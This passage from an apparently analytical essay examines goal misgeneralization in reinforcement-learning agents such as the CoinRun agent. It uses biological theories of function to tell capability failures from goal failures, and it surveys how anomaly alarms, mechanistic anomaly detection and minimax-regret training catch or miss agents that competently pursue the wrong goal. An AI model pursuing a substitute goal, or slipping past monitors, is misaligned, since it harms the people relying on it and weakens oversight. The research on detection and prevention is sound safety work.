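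Saying that some Normal condition is missing only classifies the failure, but a claim about *which* condition is missing can turn out to be false. Suppose a researcher says that *K* fails only because the coin is off the route. If the agent then jumps over a coin directly in its path, the researcher is wrong and should look for an explanation in the jumping component or in some response to coins. The claim is most informative when the researcher makes it before the test, since anyone can find a suitable condition afterwards.

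### Capability failures fit the description too

Shah and colleagues' sphere-following agent got stuck when they flipped its view upside down. Its parameters were the same as in training, and its visual components had presumably always relied on an upright view. These components too were sound, but a Normal condition was missing. So "Normal working with a condition missing" can't define goal misgeneralization, because it also covers capability failures like this one.

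Fagerberg distinguishes two kinds of mismatch that might help to separate them. In a "fuel failure", a trait lacks something it needs for its most immediate function, as lungs do where there is no breathable air. In a "signal failure", the trait does its immediate job, but in response to a misleading input. For example, a gosling that hatches in front of a fox may become attached to the fox, because its imprinting mechanism has worked as it should and attached it to the first large moving thing it saw. The CoinRun agent's behavior looks like a signal failure, while getting stuck looks more like a fuel failure.

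However, the match is imperfect. In the agent with the flipped view, the components that control movement may have responded to the picture as they always had, while the picture misrepresented which way was up. That would be a signal failure, but the result was incompetence. A component that drives the agent to the right regardless of the screen doesn't fit neatly into either of Fagerberg's categories, because it has what it needs to move the agent and isn't responding to a misleading input.

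It is more useful to ask which functions in the series have lost their conditions. In CoinRun, only the more remote function of reaching the coin lost a condition. The nearer functions (moving, jumping, avoiding monsters) still worked together, so the agent could still travel through the level. When the view was upside down, the nearer functions lost a condition, so the more remote ones failed too. Many cases will lie in between. If new textures hid a few of the platforms, the agent might get through most levels and fall into pits in the rest, and classifying this as one kind of failure or the other would be arbitrary.

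### Components as each other's surroundings

So far the conditions have mostly been facts about the game, but a component inside a network has no direct access to the game and only receives numbers from other components. Millikan makes a similar point about organisms, saying that the most important part of a trait's environment is typically the rest of the organism. Fagerberg calls the failures that result from this dependence "somatic mismatches". For example, when the vagus nerve, which helps regulate the heartbeat, is overactive, the heart slows down too much. The heart is responding correctly to the signal it receives, and the fault is in the nerve.

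The distinction between malformed components and missing conditions is still useful, provided that one says which part is in question, since the same event is a malformation from one point of view and a missing condition from another. In the heart example, the overactive nerve is dysfunctional and the heart is not. With a network, an investigator can trace a wrong signal back from one component to the one before it. If the source is altered weights, there is a malformation. If all the weights are as training left them, the source is the network's input, such as the picture on the screen.

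The maze-solving mouse shows why the tracing matters. Suppose it ignores distant cheese because a tendency to head for the corner outweighs the signal from the cheese-tracking channels that Mini and colleagues found. The tendency has then lost the condition that made it useful, because the cheese is no longer near the corner. The channels still do their immediate job, but they also lack a condition they depended on, namely that the rest of the network doesn't pull the mouse the other way. Unlike the position of the cheese, that condition isn't directly a fact about the maze.

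### Normal working and acceptable behaviour

A component can be sound even when what the system does is objectionable. Suppose a credit-scoring network denies a reliable customer a mortgage because of a pattern of accounts that no longer indicates risk. The component that lowered her score may have worked just as it did in training, but the denial is still unfair, and the bank is responsible for using the network on customers unlike those in its training data.

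According to Veit, the philosopher Peter Schwartz objects to Matthewson and Griffiths that something can go wrong *for* an organism without anything being wrong *with* it. Schwartz would reserve "disease" for cases where something is wrong with the organism, which Veit thinks is too narrow for medicine. For networks, the distinction seems right and worth keeping. When the coin is moved, something goes wrong for the people who wanted it collected, though there may be nothing wrong with any component of the network.

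One can also say that the agent as a whole has made a mistake. *Biological mistake theory and the question of function* argues that mistakes, such as confusing food with poison or taking bait, are a distinct phenomenon and not just a kind of malfunction. For example, a fish may take bait even though its eyes and jaws work very well.

Sound components can even make the outcome worse. Langosco and colleagues warn that an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent one risks only accidents. A failure to perform a function also doesn't have to be bad for anyone. Cofnas points out that where there are no cats, mice's mechanisms for escaping cats never perform their function, and the mice are better off.

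## Does the difference matter for detecting and preventing failures?

The CoinRun agent ran past the coin when it was moved, even though its weights were just as training had left them. Inspecting the agent for damage would not have predicted this, so an engineer has to look at the levels too. On the statistical reading, the engineer should watch for any input or internal activity that was rare in training. On the Normal-conditions reading, the engineer should find out what conditions a component's past success depended on and check whether they still hold.

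### Do unusual signals give a warning?

A statistical alarm is easy to build because the engineer doesn't need to know what any component is for. The engineer records a score at every step of training, such as the probability of the agent's preferred move, and sets a threshold, for instance one that 5 per cent of the training scores fall below. When the agent is in use, any score below the threshold sets off the alarm. With that threshold, the alarm will also go off on about 5 per cent of ordinary steps.

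Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested alarms of this sort on CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent in the usual way, with every coin at the end of the level, and a second agent on levels with displaced coins. The second agent acted as a mentor and chose the first agent's next move whenever the alarm went off. They ran the experiments on 1,000 random seeds and compared alarms that called the mentor equally often.

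Five of the alarms measured how undecided the agent was about its next move. Each helped the agent collect more coins than it did alone, even with very few calls to the mentor, and the five did not differ significantly from one another. But calling the mentor at random moments worked significantly better. The alarms mostly went off at the wall on the far right, after the agent had passed the coin, and rarely when it came across the displaced coin.

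This timing makes sense if a component drives the agent to the right whatever is on the screen. The next move is then just as clear when the coin is in the wrong place. The situation becomes unfamiliar when the agent reaches the wall without touching a coin, because in training the level would have ended by then.

Trinh and colleagues then tried a novelty detector called Deep SVDD, a separate network that learns to map familiar observations into as small a sphere as possible. It scores a new observation by its distance from the sphere's centre. With the screen image as input, it barely improved on the first five alarms, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. It did better when given the activity of the agent's second-to-last layer, roughly matching random calls, but its alarms had no apparent connection with the displaced coin.

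To find out how good an alarm could be, they trained two controllers to decide when to call the mentor, using the altered levels themselves. Engineers could rarely do this in practice, because they would need to know the shift in advance. Both controllers did far better than any of the alarms, but in different ways.

| What the controller received | Calls with the coin present | Calls with the coin absent |
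|---|---|---|
| The picture on the screen | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's second-last layer | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The controller that received the agent's internal activity tended to call for help near ledges, where many of the coins were. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. The result doesn't establish this, since the controller may have relied on ledges because they were an easier cue. Langosco and colleagues' agents also touched visible coins more often than invisible ones, so the coin must have had some effect on their moves. Still, if the coin hardly affects an agent's internal activity, an alarm based on that activity can't make much use of the coin.

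*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand control to an expert across 19 tasks, including grid mazes, video games and robotic manipulation. Calling the expert at random was again hard to beat, and no method came first in more than three tasks. Simple confidence scores did significantly better than Deep SVDD in ten tasks, although Deep SVDD had done better on displaced coins. But the shifts included changes in maze size, difficulty and block colour, so these results apply mainly to capability failures.

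Alarms can also go off when nothing is wrong. An image classifier may be shown a new class of object, such as a frog when it has no category for frogs, or a familiar object in unfamiliar conditions, such as rain. In *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), seven detectors had trouble telling these cases apart. When they rejected a large share of the new objects, they also rejected a large share of the altered images that the classifier had labelled correctly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) criticizes alarms based on a model's uncertainty, such as disagreement among several trained copies, because they get worse at separating familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones as the amount of familiar data grows.

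Even with better detectors, people would still have to decide which unfamiliar inputs should trigger an alarm. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes the boundaries of a training distribution as fuzzy. According to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), altered inputs range from harmless corruptions to ones that invalidate the task, with no agreed place to draw the line. Some researchers think a model should cope with every familiar object in unfamiliar conditions. On their view, an agent should still collect a coin that has been moved, so the remedy for a failure is to improve the agent rather than raise an alarm.

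The Normal-conditions reading does give a criterion for raising an alarm, which is that a change has removed something a component needs. Applying it requires knowing what the component needs. A related proposal, mechanistic anomaly detection, is to flag outputs that did not arise for their usual reasons. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests for this by checking how well trusted examples explain an output. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) found no detector that worked on all its models and tasks. Even a perfect detector might not flag the agent's failure when the coin is moved, because the agent still goes right for its usual reasons.

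### Changing one condition at a time

Instead of waiting for an alarm, an engineer can guess which condition a component relied on, change it and leave everything else alone. Suppose there are three hypotheses about a CoinRun agent: it moves right whatever it sees, it heads for the end wall, or it heads for the coin. All three predict success on every training level, so a test needs altered levels. It could go like this:

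1. Generate a few hundred new levels of the training kind and record the agent's path through each.
2. Choose some changes, and write down what each hypothesis predicts for them.
3. Make an altered copy of every level for each change, with the same layout, monsters and random seed.
4. Run the agent on the copies and compare its paths with the original ones.

| Change | Moves right | Heads for the end wall | Heads for the coin |
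|---|---|---|---|
| None | Collects the coin | Collects the coin | Collects the coin |
| New textures | Collects the coin | Collects the coin | Collects the coin |
| Coin halfway along the agent's route | Collects the coin | Collects the coin | Collects the coin |
| Coin on a ledge off the route | Misses the coin | Misses the coin | Collects the coin |
| Permeable end wall halfway along, coin still at the far end | Goes through and collects the coin | Stays at the wall | Goes through and collects the coin |

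The ledge and the permeable wall together distinguish all three hypotheses. Langosco and colleagues' agent generally ignored displaced coins and always went through a permeable wall, which fits the hypothesis that it moves right. The other two changes are controls. If the agent fails with new textures, its vision is faulty, and the engineer has to deal with that first. If it collects a coin halfway along its route, it needs the coin to be on the route, but the coin doesn't have to be at the end.

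A single run proves little, since an agent that seeks coins may sometimes miss one. Langosco and colleagues give a formula for weighing such evidence. If *η*(*R*) is the prior probability that the agent pursues goal *R*, then after it takes the path *τ*,

*η*(*R* | *τ*) ∝ *p*<sub>agt</sub>(*τ* | *R*) *η*(*R*).

Suppose an agent that moves right would miss the coin on 95 per cent of ledge levels, and an agent that seeks coins would miss it on 5 per cent. Each miss then multiplies the odds of "moves right" over "seeks coins" by 19, so three misses on independent levels multiply them by 19³, or 6,859. On an unaltered level both agents would take much the same path, so observing the path hardly changes the odds.

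These tests examine the agent as a whole. To test a particular component *K*, the engineer can use one of Geiger and colleagues' interchange interventions. The engineer runs a ledge level but replaces *K*'s activity with its activity from the matching level where the coin is at the end. If *K* drives the agent to the right regardless of the coin, the swap should make no difference. The engineer can then replace *K*'s activity with its average over many situations. If the agent still runs to the right as before, *K* was not needed for that behaviour, and another component may have been responsible.

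Changing an agent's surroundings can also correct a mistaken impression of what it uses. *HackAtari* (2024) describes agents that learned to play the video game Pong by following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Importance maps, which mark the parts of the picture that affect an agent's output, highlighted the ball as well as both paddles, so an observer could easily have thought the agents were tracking the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) presents a larger collection of over 224 variations on Atari games, each of which alters or removes a specific part of a game. Most make the game simpler, so an agent that does worse on those can't have failed because the task was harder.

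Sometimes an engineer can predict a failure by reading the agent's policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, which people can read. The agent trained in a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place. The tree showed that the agent had not learned the general task, and the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. The case study treats this as goal misgeneralization, but getting stuck is a capability failure by Langosco and colleagues' criterion.

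The main difficulty with such tests is that nobody can list every condition a component relied on. Gravity, jump height and the direction in which levels run never varied in training, and an engineer might not think to change any of them. Changing conditions one at a time would also miss some failures, such as when an agent can manage if either of two landmarks is removed but not if both are. Testing every combination of 20 conditions that either hold or don't would take over a million altered versions of a level, compared with 20 for changing them one at a time.

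### Training on levels that separate the goals

An engineer who knows that the coin's position matters can vary it in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies a way to find distinguishing levels without knowing in advance which condition matters. It uses regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return that the agent gets. For a policy *π* on a level *θ*,

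regret(*π*, *θ*) = max<sub>*π*′</sub> *V*(*π*′, *θ*) − *V*(*π*, *θ*),

where *V* is the expected return and *π*′ ranges over all policies.

Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that a share *α* of the levels distinguish the substitute goal from the intended one. An agent that pursues the substitute goal perfectly loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average return is at most *α* below the best possible, or 0.01 if one level in a hundred is distinguishing. If training only gets within *ε* of the best average, and *α* is no larger than *ε*, it may produce this agent.

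Minimax-regret training aims to minimize an agent's regret on its worst levels rather than its average regret. An adversary program picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. If a mouse ignores the cheese and goes to the corner, the adversary can choose levels that all have the cheese elsewhere, which may raise the mouse's average regret from 0.01 to 1. With a perfect adversary, an agent within *ε* of the minimax-regret optimum is also within *ε* of the best return on any distribution of the available levels.

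Real adversaries are less thorough. One method samples levels and replays those with high regret, while another, called ACCEL, also edits those levels to make new ones. The researchers compared both methods with random sampling in three maze games. In each game, they varied the share of distinguishing levels and tested the agents on 256 distinguishing levels.

Agents trained with random sampling misgeneralized until about 10 per cent of the training levels were distinguishing, both in a game where the cheese was usually in the corner and in a version of the keys and chests game. In a game where the cheese was usually on a dish, 1 per cent was enough. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1 per cent distinguishing levels. ACCEL with the exact regret was robust in every game at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

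To calculate the exact regret, the researchers had to find the best possible return by solving each maze with a separate algorithm. Researchers usually have to estimate this return, for example from the highest return that the agent has achieved on the level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than random sampling in the keys and chests game. The distinguishing levels had ten keys but only three chests, so an agent was unlikely to get a high return by luck. If an agent has never done well on a level, the estimate will be low, and the adversary may then skip levels that the agent needs.

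Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that existing regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem worsens as environments get larger. Their estimate does better, especially in large environments, but they aim to improve generalization overall rather than to prevent goal misgeneralization specifically.

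No method of choosing levels can help if all the available levels reward both goals equally. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general result of this kind. Suppose two goals call for the same optimal behaviour in every training situation but diverge badly in some other situation. If a training procedure can produce any capable agent that does best in training, it can produce one that pursues the wrong goal. The proof shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is. If the original mix contained no levels that distinguish the goals, ACCEL could still prevent misgeneralization, but only if its edits could create such levels.

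The reward also has to be correct on the distinguishing levels. Designers may never have thought about such unusual cases, and if the reward is wrong there, an adversary that concentrates on those levels could train the mistake into the agent.

### When the history is missing or too long

Someone who uses another company's model is unlikely to have a full record of its training. Even with a record, training-data attribution takes a lot of computation for a large network.

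Brown and Young show that a short description of training can be enough to predict some behaviour. Their method uses the colours and shapes of the objects an agent trained on, and the order of training. In a simplified version, every colour and shape starts with a value of zero, and an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training on an object raises both values equally until they add up to, say, 2.

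After training on a red cross, an agent values red at 1 and crosses at 1. If it next trains on a red ring, the ring is already worth 1 because it is red, so training adds only 0.5 to red and 0.5 to rings. The red cross is now worth 2.5 and the red ring 2, so the agent should prefer the cross even though it trained on the ring last.

The full method also estimates how quickly agents learn each feature and how much training on one feature changes the value of another. It has 57 fitted numbers for 298 agents, each with 4.8 million parameters. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. A version that used only the last stage did worse, but one that left out the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full method. Brown and Young used one network design, only mazes, and one random seed per agent,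 so the method may not work as well elsewhere.

### Combining an alarm with a test

An alarm can draw attention to a condition that nobody thought to test, but by itself it creates a lot of work. Suppose 1 per cent of the levels an agent meets have a coin off the agent's route, another 10 per cent have new textures, and the alarm goes off on all of these and on 5 per cent of the rest. It then goes off on 15.45 per cent of levels, and only about one alarm in fifteen is due to a coin.

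The engineer can use the flagged levels to decide what to test. In a flagged level where the agent failed, they change the unusual features back one at a time. If the agent still fails with the old textures but succeeds with the coin back on the route, the engineer can add a specific check for coins off the route. That check would ignore new textures, while the general alarm could stay in place for conditions nobody has tested yet.

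Flagged levels can also be useful for further training, even without a reward. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent keep learning on levels with displaced coins but gave it no reward information there. This agent went back for the coin in a situation where the ordinary agent stayed stuck against the wall. Their method needs examples of levels where the coin is not at the end, and an alarm is one way to collect them.

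On both readings, the fix for CoinRun is to add displaced coins to the training levels. This makes such coins less unusual, which matters on the statistical reading, and gives the network's components a history in which running right was not always enough, which matters on the Normal-conditions reading. The two readings differ on new textures. On the statistical reading, developers would also add these to training because they are rare, while on the Normal-conditions reading they would first test whether the textures affect anything the agent needs.

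The readings also differ on how many training levels need displaced coins. In one of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, only 2 per cent of the training levels have randomly placed coins, so displaced coins are still rare. An alarm for rare levels could go off whenever a displaced coin appeared, even if the agent had learned to collect it.
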